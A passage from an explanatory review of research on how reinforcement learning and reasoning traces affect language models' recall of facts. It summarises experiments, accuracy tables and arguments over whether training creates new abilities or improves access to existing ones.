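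Gemini saw sample questions and answers during knowledge acquisition, so its problem was probably less extreme. Still, reinforcement learning gave it much more practice at listing every valid answer.

### Rewarding one-word answers

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, studied reinforcement learning without reasoning, using facts that models had learned in pretraining. Each question was single-hop, meaning it asked for one fact, such as the year the Titanic sank. They told the models to reply with a single entity and no reasoning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the answers, so different wordings of a correct answer could earn the reward.

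The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of four question sets. TriviaQA contains trivia, Natural Questions comes from real Google searches, PopQA includes many questions about obscure subjects, and SimpleQA contains especially hard questions. The training sets had between 2,000 and 10,000 questions.

A model could also score better by memorizing facts from the training questions. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues searched for training questions similar to each test question and used Qwen2.5-72B to check whether any pair asked for the same fact. They removed 511 of the 11,313 TriviaQA test questions and 310 of the 3,610 from Natural Questions. Questions about different properties of the same person did not count as a match.

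The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, in percent:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Yang and colleagues report an average relative gain of about 27%, which matches the average over all twelve results in the table. A relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting score, so Llama's 16-point improvement on Natural Questions is a relative gain of 54%. Without SimpleQA, the average relative gain would be 36%, and the average improvement would be about 10 percentage points.

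These are large improvements for models that write no trace. After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well on Natural Questions as the untrained 72-billion-parameter one, which scored 34.6%. The same training raised the larger model's score to 49.6%. Models trained on one question set usually improved on the others too, except on SimpleQA.

The researchers also tested reasoning traces without reinforcement learning by prompting the original models to think step by step. This helped in some cases, but reinforcement learning without a trace did better for every model on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. However, none of the three models had a built-in thinking mode, so prompting them may be a weak test of what traces can do. Other ways of training on the same questions also brought smaller gains on these three sets.

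### Answers that are easier to mark

Some of the improvement may come from clearer answers. To check the judge, Yang and colleagues had people mark 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that people considered wrong, which is good evidence that the models hadn't learned to fool it. But it rejected some correct answers, accepting 45 of the 56 from before training and 59 of the 64 from after.

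The judge therefore recognized about 80% of correct answers at first and 92% later. If the same rates applied to Qwen on Natural Questions, its true accuracy would have risen from about 27% to 37%, a gain of 10 points instead of the reported 13. The correction is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that most of the gain was real.

How answers are graded matters even more during training. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer, the gains on Natural Questions shrank to between 1.4 and 3.7 points. Many correct answers received no reward because their wording differed from the reference.

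### Which answers improved?

To see how close the original models were to the right answers, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. They then took the questions each model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, and counted how many it answered correctly after training.

Reinforcement learning was much better at promoting answers that the model already sometimes gave than answers that never appeared in its samples. On Natural Questions, training fixed about 52% of these failures when 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been correct and about 84% when at least 65 had been, but only 6% to 13% when none had been.

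These repair rates exaggerate the overall benefit because they leave out questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Any change to a model will turn some borderline failures into successes and some borderline successes into failures. The accuracy table includes both kinds of change, so it measures the gain better.

A model that fails all 128 attempts may still be able to produce the correct answer. If it has a 1% chance of being right on each attempt, all 128 will fail 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). The model could probably produce some of the repaired answers in this group before they were repaired, but only rarely.

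The pass@k results fit this explanation. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The trained models often did as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, most of the difference disappeared, because the original models could usually find the answers too. But with that many attempts, a model can also guess some answers correctly, especially when a question has only a few plausible answers.

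### Learning from questions the model always failed

Yang and colleagues also asked which training questions had produced the gain. They sorted the questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions by the number of correct answers in 128 samples, trained separate models on equally large groups, and measured how much of the full gain each group recovered:

recovery = (accuracy with the group − original accuracy) / (accuracy with all the data − original accuracy)

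Qwen's full gain on Natural Questions was from 21.4% to 34.1%, so recovering 83% of it would bring accuracy to about 32%.

| Correct answers in 128 samples | Average recovery of the full gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The questions with no correct samples made up about 18% of the training data, but they were the most useful group. Training on them and the middle group together recovered the whole gain on average.

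Part of the explanation is in the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This policy gradient method uses the mean reward of a group of answers as its baseline, and also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Yang and colleagues sampled five answers at a time. If one is correct, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct answer gets a weight of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. If four are correct, each correct answer gets only +0.5. A rare success therefore gets four times the weight of a common one. If all five are correct, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens 59% of the time for a question the model gets right 90% of the time.

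The model also makes 40 attempts at each question over eight passes through the data. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of being right, the model has a 33% chance of answering correctly at least once. The reward then makes that answer more likely on the next pass.

This makes the failure on SimpleQA harder to explain. Models of this size may never have learned most of the facts, in which case better recall couldn't help. Yang and colleagues mention this possibility but attribute the failure mainly to rare rewards, because the models started with only about 4% accuracy. That explanation is less likely, because rewards were at least as rare at first for the questions with no correct samples, and training on those worked well. Models trained on the other question sets also failed to improve on SimpleQA, even though they had earned plenty of rewards.

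### Reinforcement learning with a trace

Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which wrote reasoning traces. They gave a higher reward for an exact match than for a longer response containing the correct answer.

They compared this model with one they had finetuned on 40,000 of the original model's correct traces. They tested both on TriviaQA and four other question sets, including HotpotQA (multi-hop questions) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions).

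Two scores measure whether the model's answers are correct. Exact match requires an answer to be the same as a reference answer, apart from details such as capitalization. For the more lenient score, GPT-5-mini picks out the one answer the model seems most committed to, which counts as correct if it contains a reference answer. Picking out a single answer prevents a model from scoring well by listing many guesses.

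| Test | Score | Original model | Finetuned on its own correct traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Exact match | 36.5% | 38.8% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | Extracted answer | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | Exact match | 6.0% | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Natural Questions | Extracted answer | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | Exact match | 7.5% | 7.3% | 17.0% |
| HotpotQA | Extracted answer | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
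| SimpleQA | Exact match | 1.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| SimpleQA | Extracted answer | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| StrategyQA | Exact match | 71.5% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning raised exact match by 27.1 points but raised the extracted-answer score by only 9.9. The original model often knew the answer but put it in a longer sentence, which counts as wrong under exact match. So nearly two thirds of the exact-match gain came from the form of the answers. On HotpotQA, exact match rose by 9.5 points and the extracted-answer score by 2.1, so more than three quarters of the gain came from form.

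The reward encouraged this change, because a bare answer received twice the reward of the same answer in a sentence. Finetuning on correct traces did not encourage it, because Ma and Hewitt counted a trace as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in the response. This helps explain why exact match hardly changed for that model. The extracted scores give a fairer comparison, in which the two methods differ by 6.2 points on TriviaQA instead of 24.8.

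Some of the remaining gain on TriviaQA may come from facts in the training questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that this experiment doesn't separate better access to old facts from exposure to new ones. The training used about 40,000 questions. Yang and colleagues used a quarter as many, and their set overlapped with 4.5% of the test. The smaller gains on the other question sets suggest that exposure to TriviaQA facts isn't the whole explanation.

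### Did the traces get better?

Ma and Hewitt read examples of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning traces and found no consistent improvement after reinforcement learning. In many cases where only the trained model was right, it reached the answer earlier. The average trace length on TriviaQA rose only from 94 to 107 tokens, whereas we might expect more thorough traces if the model had learned to reason better about facts.

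Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then answered Abdul Hamid. The trained model's whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Ma and Hewitt argue in *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, Columbia University's summary of the work, that such a short trace can still reflect better judgment, because the model recognizes that it needs no further thought. The short trace could equally reflect the effect Yang and colleagues found, in which the right answer becomes more likely without any reasoning.

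The trained model also improved on a mathematics test, from 80.9% to 83.9%, although it had practiced only trivia. This suggests that training changed something other than its access to facts. But when the prompt told the model to think step by step, it scored 80.4% both before and after training, so the gain may not be a lasting improvement in mathematical reasoning.

Traces were already useful before this training. When Ma and Hewitt forced the original GPT-OSS-20B to leave its trace empty, its extracted score on TriviaQA fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. The drop may overstate the value of reasoning, because the model had learned to answer after a trace and the unfamiliar format may itself have lowered the score.

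The experiments didn't include a model trained with reinforcement learning to answer without a reasoning trace. The closest equivalent is a model finetuned to give the correct TriviaQA answer after a short filler phrase. It did much worse than the original model, giving the correct answer in only about 26% of its responses. But it learned by copying answers rather than from rewards for its own attempts, so its result doesn't show what those rewards would have achieved without a reasoning trace.

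### Stated facts and implied facts

The two studies found similar gains on TriviaQA. Reinforcement learning added 6.4 to 11.0 points for the three models without reasoning traces, and 9.9 points for GPT-OSS-20B with them. Traces may still help, because GPT-OSS-20B was already using them before the training, and they may have contributed up to 15 points to its starting score. The comparison is imprecise because the studies used different models and scoring methods.

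These results do show that a reward can greatly improve recall of stated facts even when the model writes no reasoning trace. If the model has stored "Rudyard Kipling" as a possible answer to a question during pretraining, the reward only needs to make that answer more likely than the alternatives. Better answers to such questions are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to reason.

To state an implied fact, a model has to combine other facts. Balesni and colleagues used supervised finetuning to train models to answer directly, but the models did not learn to combine facts this way. Rewarding direct answers would have a similar problem, because reinforcing a correct answer to one two-hop question may not teach the model to combine the facts needed for another.

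Chaudhry and colleagues' reasoning model did much better on syllogisms than their reward-only version, which is the best evidence that reasoning traces help with implied facts. The reasoning model kept this advantage on the second knowledge structure, so better recall of the practiced facts can't fully explain it.

This comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasoning trace, because only the reasoning model was bootstrapped with example traces. Those examples may have taught it useful habits, such as following a chain from a category to its parent, but it needs a trace to carry them out in writing.

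### A comparison of all four versions

*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang et al., 2026) comes closest to a full comparison on open models, using Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. The paper mainly tests a method that trains a model to write out missing facts, but its baselines include models with and without reinforcement learning, each answering with and without a reasoning trace. The facts came from pretraining, and the prompt also supplied up to ten related facts, after the researchers removed any that contained the answer.

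The models trained on multi-hop questions. In the table, the scores on familiar question sets come from models trained on other questions from the same set. The scores on new sets come from a model trained only on HotpotQA. The single-hop scores are averages over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA.

| Model and test | Neither | Trace only | Reward only | Trace and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
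| Qwen2.5-7B, familiar multi-hop sets | 24.4% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, new multi-hop set | 12.0% | 21.6% | 12.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, new single-hop sets | 32.8% | 32.4% | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, familiar multi-hop sets | 26.4% | 26.1% | 30.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, new multi-hop set | 14.4% | 40.8% | 16.8% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, new single-hop sets | 33.8% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 39.2% |

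The new multi-hop set, Bamboogle, gives the clearest evidence that reasoning traces help. On its 125 questions, the reward alone added only one correct answer for Qwen2.5-7B and three for Qwen3-8B, while both models did far better with a trace. Adding the reward to the trace improved Qwen2.5-7B further, as we would expect if training teaches a model to use its traces. It did not improve Qwen3-8B, which already had a thinking mode.

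On the familiar multi-hop sets, however, the reward helped even when the model answered without a reasoning trace, and adding a trace gave Qwen2.5-7B no further improvement. A model may learn patterns in a question set that let it guess better without combining facts. The related facts in the prompt may also make guessing easier. Multi-hop questions are therefore not always a good test of whether a model can chain facts.

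The single-hop results for Qwen2.5-7B conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who raised the same model's TriviaQA score by more than 10 points. When Ying and colleagues tested a version of that method as a baseline, the score rose only from 51.6% to 52.0%. They trained for one pass through about 14,000 HotpotQA questions, while Yang and colleagues used eight passes through 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The shorter training and the change from multi-hop to single-hop questions could both have reduced the gain. A reward without a reasoning trace can improve recall, but not under all conditions.

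### Reasoning outside the trace

Qwen3-8B's single-hop score was slightly higher with the reward and no trace than with a trace and no reward. This may be because a model can still reason in its answer when its thinking mode is switched off. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen3 models on mathematics (*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2026). With thinking switched off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, but its answers also grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Words and phrases that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", became ten times as common.

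Zhu and colleagues also identified a small part of the model's internal state that differs between the two modes. When they set this part to the values it would have had before training, 75% of the gain disappeared. Much of the apparent improvement in answering without thinking therefore came from the model's existing ability to think.

This probably had little effect on Yang and colleagues' results, because their three main models have no separate thinking mode and were told to name a single entity. It may not explain Qwen3-8B's single-hop scores either. If that model had been reasoning in its answers, it should also have improved on Bamboogle, where it remained far below the versions with a trace.

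Chaudhry and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could already think before answering. If their reward-only version had started to reason in its answers, it would have gained some of the benefit of a reasoning trace, and comparing it with the reasoning model would make traces look less helpful than they are.

No study seems to have compared all four versions of an open model on finetuned facts, using questions about both stated and implied facts. For implied facts, the trace-only version would be the most useful one to add. Gemini might have been able to chain some of the new facts without further training, but probably not reliably, since the Llama model that Balesni and colleagues studied needed step-by-step examples to do this well.

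## Does the training create a new ability or better access to an old one?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so it can only reinforce answers the model has already produced. Some researchers think the training makes good answers more likely but doesn't add any that the starting model couldn't have reached with enough attempts. Others think it can combine separate skills into one the starting model did not have.

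If training only improves access to an ability the model already has, developers could get some of the same benefit for finetuned facts from a better prompt or more attempts. If training can combine skills, they need to know which skills the model must have first.

### The case for better access

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them.

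In one run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. After 450 updates, the share it solved in a single attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 competition, the starting model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved.

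There is stronger evidence that the original model catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts than that it overtakes it. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on a set of 500 easier problems, and all six slightly raised the share solved within 256 attempts, from 96.2% to between 96.4% and 97.4%. On the 821 harder problems, three algorithms raised the share and three lowered it, by about two points at most. Long training may narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but more consistently, training produces a large gain on the first attempt and almost no gain within 256 attempts.

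### What pass@k can and cannot show

This argument depends on pass@k. If a model answers a question n times and c answers are correct, the usual estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain no correct answer.

If the starting model solves the same problems with valid reasoning within a feasible number of attempts, then training did not have to create the solutions. If every attempt fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the success rate may be low rather than zero. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) therefore asks whether the model can find a solution within a feasible number of samples, rather than whether the solution has zero probability.

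A model can also reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to problems that a model rarely solved. In one set of school mathematics problems, the starting model gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 rarely solved problems that it got right. Lucky guesses are a greater risk with facts. In the experiment on 120 invented celebrities, a model that knew only the list of names and guessed at random would find the right person within 256 attempts 88% of the time (1 − (119/120)²⁵⁶), which would give it a high pass@256.

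Chains of facts also make the two cases hard to tell apart, because a modest difference in the starting model's accuracy on each step can change which one we seem to see. Suppose a question takes four steps and the model gets each step right 20% of the time. It then completes the chain in 0.16% of attempts and has a 34% chance of completing it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). If training raises accuracy on each step to 90%, the model completes the chain 66% of the time, and we would probably say that it has better access to an old ability. If each step had started at 10% instead, the starting model's pass@256 would have been only 2.5%, and training to the same 90% would seem to have created a new ability.

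Examining the solutions can reveal patterns that pass@k misses, because pass@k measures only whether the final answer is right. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target, and drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could use more numbers than in training and build trees with shapes not seen in training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones.

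### Facts from two sources

Cheng and colleagues' experiments on invented biographies give some of the best evidence for the second position. They wrote 10,000 biographies whose facts would go into the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 10,000 whose facts would appear only in prompts. Half of the people appeared in both sets, which allowed questions that needed both kinds of fact.

One question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt identifies the editor as Amina Khan, and the model has to recall a fact about Ben Carter from its weights to continue the reasoning. Questions take two to five steps, and the supervised examples include each step before the answer.

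The test has three levels. On a seen path, the model has practiced the same sequence of relations with other people. On a new path, it has practiced each relation, but not in that sequence. For example, it may have practiced "business partner, then job" and "business partner, then spouse", and must now answer "spouse, then job". At the hardest level, the path includes a relation, such as "advisor", that did not appear in any training question.

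A model given supervised training on 180,919 of these mixed questions scored 90.3% on seen paths, 76.3% on new paths and 18.4% on unseen relations. (The paper's appendix gives 7.8% on unseen relations for what appears to be the same training.) Another model was trained on questions about facts in its weights and, separately, on questions about facts in the prompt. It scored 35.2%, 28.2% and 24.1% on the mixed questions, which is much worse than the first model on seen and new paths but slightly better on unseen relations.

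Cheng and colleagues then added reinforcement learning on mixed questions, with a reward for the final answer. The table shows percent accuracy for their main model and for Llama-3.2-1B. "Components" means supervised training on the two separate kinds of question, and "mixed" means supervised training on mixed questions.

| Training | Qwen: seen paths | New paths | Unseen relations | Llama: seen paths | New paths | Unseen relations |
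|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 26.8 | 26.9 | 22.4 | 14.9 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Components, then reward | 82.0 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 74.9 | 58.8 | 36.9 |
| Mixed | 71.9 | 60.2 | 26.1 | 51.3 | 41.0 | 10.5 |
| Mixed, then reward | 79.3 | 67.4 | 33.1 | 83.8 | 71.5 | 17.1 |

Models that started with the components did much better on unseen relations, averaging 48.8% over three training runs with Qwen, compared with 31.5% for models that started with mixed questions. Models taught only one of the two components before reinforcement learning did not generalize this way.

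Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds a new skill only when the model has both components, and otherwise amplifies skills it already has. That conclusion is too strong for the two easier levels, seen and new paths. The Llama model that had started with mixed questions gained more than 30 points on both, and finished well ahead of the one that had started with the components. Learning the components separately seems to matter mainly when a question involves an unfamiliar relation.

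### Was the combined skill new?

The model that began with the components did clearly better after reinforcement learning than before it, even when both versions had 512 attempts per question. For the model that began with mixed questions, the improvement had disappeared by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues take the lasting improvement in the first model as evidence that reinforcement learning taught it a skill it had lacked.

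The gap shows that the training did more than reorder answers that the model often gave. But the starting model could already answer about a quarter of the mixed questions, and training on just fifty of them improved it noticeably, with either reinforcement learning or supervised training. This suggests that the model already had most of what it needed and was missing a fairly small step.

Cheng and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, and found its first wrong step each time. Before, 86% of these steps involved a fact from the prompt, and on average they came 18.5% of the way along the chain. Afterwards, 70% involved a fact from the weights, and on average they came 71.8% of the way along. This suggests that the model had learned to use the prompt and move between the two sources, and that recalling facts from its weights had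 become its main weakness.

The component questions were chains of two to five steps, so the model had practiced chaining within each source before any reinforcement learning. Only chaining across sources was new. In the task that Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini, by contrast, every fact is in the weights. Cheng and colleagues tested questions of that kind after supervised training, and the model scored 94.0% on seen paths, 82.3% on new paths and 3.7% on unseen relations. Their reinforcement learning results are all for mixed questions, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning would fix the much larger failure on unseen relations.

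Supervised training also improved results on unseen relations. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on component questions and mixed questions together, it reached 43.3%. Training on component questions first, followed by reinforcement learning on 12,800 mixed questions, gave 50.9%. The combined supervised training therefore achieved about 70% of reinforcement learning's gain over training on components alone. Supervised training on those 12,800 questions did much worse when it came after the component training instead of alongside it, possibly because the later training partly overwrote what the model had learned earlier.

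### What the model needs to practice

Qu argues that the question has no general answer because it depends on what the model can do before training. If a model sometimes produces whole solutions, training only has to amplify them. A model that can do each step separately but almost never completes a solution has a composition problem. A model that can't do some of the steps has to learn them first. For example, if Gemini could recall that gruds are a type of abme and that abmes are rony, but never wrote the two facts one after the other, it would have a composition problem. If it could never go from abmes back to gruds, it would lack a step.

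As an example of composition, Qu cites a 2025 experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues. Their models first learned functions such as f and g separately, then learned through reinforcement learning to calculate f(g(x)), a combination withheld from the earlier training.

Having the separate skills is not always enough for a model to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. In Qu's tests with three small models, some versions could perform every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. They could learn from it after supervised training on a modest number of examples of the combination. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar case with chains of algebra problems. When the supervised data included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When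 the data included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve the separate problems. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan's result. Qu's account offers a way to reconcile them, because it suggests that whether a model can learn from the reward depends on whether it already produces the combination occasionally.

The result also depends on whether the reinforcement learning includes problems that combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practiced individual mathematical skills and often reached more than 69% on each, but in almost every case they failed on problems that required two of these skills together. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practiced on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared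 with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combinations also improves the individual skills, but practice on the individual skills may not be enough for combinations. When Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on the component questions, the model's scores on mixed questions stayed below 29% at all three levels.

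Chaudhry and colleagues met both conditions. They gave Gemini example traces with complete chains before reinforcement learning began, and many of their 974 questions could be answered only by combining facts. Because Gemini had these examples, the results don't show whether it would have learned to chain facts without them. The researchers also didn't measure how often Gemini completed a chain before training, so the improvement could be amplification, composition or some of each. The similar scores on the second knowledge structure show only that the improvement wasn't limited to the practiced facts.

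### Facts the model had failed to recall

Better access is the more likely explanation for gains in recalling single facts. When Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on rare facts, its accuracy on common facts it had previously failed to recall rose from 0% to 10.1%.

The starting score of 0% may understate what the untrained model could do, because the researchers selected questions that it had answered wrongly three times. A question that the model gets right 30% of the time has a 34% chance of being selected this way. Suppose that the model gets 200 of 1,000 candidate questions right 30% of the time and never gets the other 800 right. About 69 of the 200 would be selected, along with all 800 of the others, and the untrained model would score about 2.4% on a fourth try. If instead it had a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, it would score about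 10% on that try.

A fourth run of the original model would directly measure the effect of selection. The low score after supervised training suggests that the effect was small, but this is weaker evidence because the training could have hidden some of it. The training taught the model to reply with only an answer to questions about facts it probably didn't know, which may have made it worse at recalling other facts.

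The comparison with the supervised model rules out the explanation that seeing the 731 training questions and their answers was enough. The model trained with reinforcement learning may still have benefited from writing more, since its responses during training could be up to 10,000 tokens long.

Zhang and colleagues also found evidence for better access without training any models. They asked models what medical codes mean, giving four options for each code. When told to answer directly, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 77.8%, and DeepSeek-V3, the corresponding model without reasoning training, scored 54.1%. The researchers then told both models to first recall the code's place in the classification. For code 57.95, that means going from the chapter to the group 57.0 to 57.99 and then to the code itself, which stands for replacement of a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-V3's score rose to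 71.7%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose only to 79.2%. The instruction contained no medical facts, so DeepSeek-V3 must already have had much of the knowledge.

Copying a reasoning model's traces was less useful for recall than for mathematics. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues found that a model finetuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its starting model at every number of attempts, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning did not. On the medical codes, a Qwen model finetuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses scored 38.0% with a chain of thought, compared with 47.5% for the chat version and 51.3% for a version trained to reason. Zhang and colleagues read 40 of the R1-finetuned model's wrong answers and found that in 80% of them it wrote words such as "wait" but never really gave up its first guess.

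### Six ways to train on the same questions

To find out which part of reinforcement learning helped, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in six ways on the same 731 questions. The methods differed in who wrote the training answers, how often the model produced new ones, and whether training penalized outputs with wrong answers.

Rejection-sampling finetuning samples several answers and finetunes the model only on the correct ones, much as STaR does. GRPO also makes below-average answers less likely.

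| Method | Source of the training answers | New samples | Learns from wrong answers? | Correct out of 208 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | Dataset | None | No | 2 (0.96%) |
| Rejection sampling, once | Model | Once, at the start | No | 5 (2.40%) |
| Rejection sampling, repeated | Model | For every batch | No | 20 (9.62%) |
| GRPO, fixed samples | Model | Once, at the start | Yes | 7 (3.37%) |
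| GRPO, refreshed samples | Model | Once per pass through the data | Yes | 16 (7.69%) |
| GRPO, online | Model | Before every update | Yes | 21 (10.1%) |

Repeated sampling made the largest difference. It raised the score of rejection sampling by 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.5) and that of GRPO by 6.7 points (2.9 to 11.1). The two methods with fixed samples also help to estimate how much selection explains. They used the model's own responses, so they were less likely to disturb its recall, yet they gave only five and seven correct answers. Selection therefore probably accounts for at most about a third of the 21 correct answers.

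Repeatedly finetuning a model on its own successful traces can make false statements rare, even though the training ignores wrong answers and never penalizes them. Suppose a model begins half of its traces with a true statement, which leads to the right answer 70% of the time, and half with a false one, which does so 30% of the time. Then 70% of the successful traces begin with the true statement, and if finetuning makes the model reproduce that mix exactly, so will 70% of its new traces. With a fixed set of samples, the improvement stops there. If the model is instead finetuned again on the successful traces among its new ones, the share rises to 84%, and a third round brings it to 93%.

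### Do wrong answers help?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that penalizing wrong answers adds little once sampling is repeated. Yang and colleagues, who trained models to recall facts without a reasoning trace, concluded the opposite. Their version of repeated rejection sampling did clearly worse than GRPO, and they attributed this to the lack of negative feedback in rejection sampling. On Natural Questions, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21.4% to 27.0%, while GRPO raised it to 34.1%. With Llama, accuracy on the test questions rose at first and then collapsed.

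The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 731, all failed three times | 5,000 to 10,000, easy and hard |
| Samples per question | 16 | 5 |
| New samples for rejection sampling | For every batch | Once per pass, for up to 15 passes |
| Correct answers kept | All | One per question |
| Form of the response | Up to 10,000 tokens | A single entity |
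| Test questions | 208, all failed three times | 3,300 to 10,802 |
| Rejection sampling's share of the GRPO gain | 95% | 18% to 79% |

(The figures for Yang and colleagues leave out SimpleQA, on which no method helped much.)

The difference in sampling is probably part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues gave GRPO new samples for every batch but refreshed the rejection-sampling data only after a full pass through thousands of questions. Their comparison therefore changes both how fresh the samples are and whether the training uses wrong answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, refreshing GRPO's samples once per pass instead of before every update reduced correct answers from 21 to 16, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

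The mix of easy and hard questions may also matter. Yang and colleagues' rejection sampling takes one correct answer from every question the model can solve, so the many easy questions have a large influence. GRPO gives more weight to rare successes, so it would concentrate on the hard questions, which were also the most useful, even if penalties for wrong answers contributed nothing. Zhang's training set contained only questions the model had failed, so easy questions could not have much influence under either method.

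The conflict is also smaller when the two studies are compared on similar questions. Zhang's questions all came from PopQA. Yang and colleagues found that rejection sampling achieved 53% to 79% of the GRPO gain on PopQA, compared with 18% to 44% on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Even ordinary supervised finetuning achieved 73% to 96% of the gain on PopQA. Supervised finetuning did far worse in Zhang's experiment, where the test asked about different relations from the training. Supervised training may therefore have helped mostly with familiar types of question.

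Negative feedback could still be useful. With 208 test questions, the confidence interval for online GRPO's advantage over repeated rejection sampling is −3.9 to +4.8 percentage points, and the upper end is nearly half of GRPO's whole gain. Penalties may also work better on short answers, where they apply directly to the wrong name, than on long responses, where they apply to every token, including those in any true statements before the mistake.

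## What in the reasoning trace does the work?

A reasoning trace could improve an answer in three ways. The network runs once for each token it writes, so a longer trace gives the model more computation before it answers. A trace may also contain related facts that make the answer easier to recall. Or it may contain premises from which the model infers the answer, such as "gruds are a type of abme" and "abmes are rony". Chaudhry and colleagues credit inference for their gains on syllogisms, but extra computation or easier recall could also raise those scores.

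Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, separated the first two effects by editing traces. They used three models whose thinking can be switched on or off, so the same facts are in the weights in both modes. For the editing experiments they used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model Chaudhry and colleagues also started from.

### Thinking about questions that need no reasoning

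The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from EntityQuestions, where each question has one of four simple forms, such as who wrote a given book. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each and sampled 100 answers to each one in both modes. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and weaker models gained more. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled the score when the model had many attempts.

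About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions are single-hop, so there is little to break into steps. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped more on the questions labeled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning, though that group was small and its confidence intervals were wide, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Still, something other than breaking questions into steps must explain the large gains on single-hop questions.

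### Replacing the trace with filler

To test the effect of computation alone, the researchers replaced each trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Accuracy on a single attempt was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, up from 20.6% with thinking off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%.

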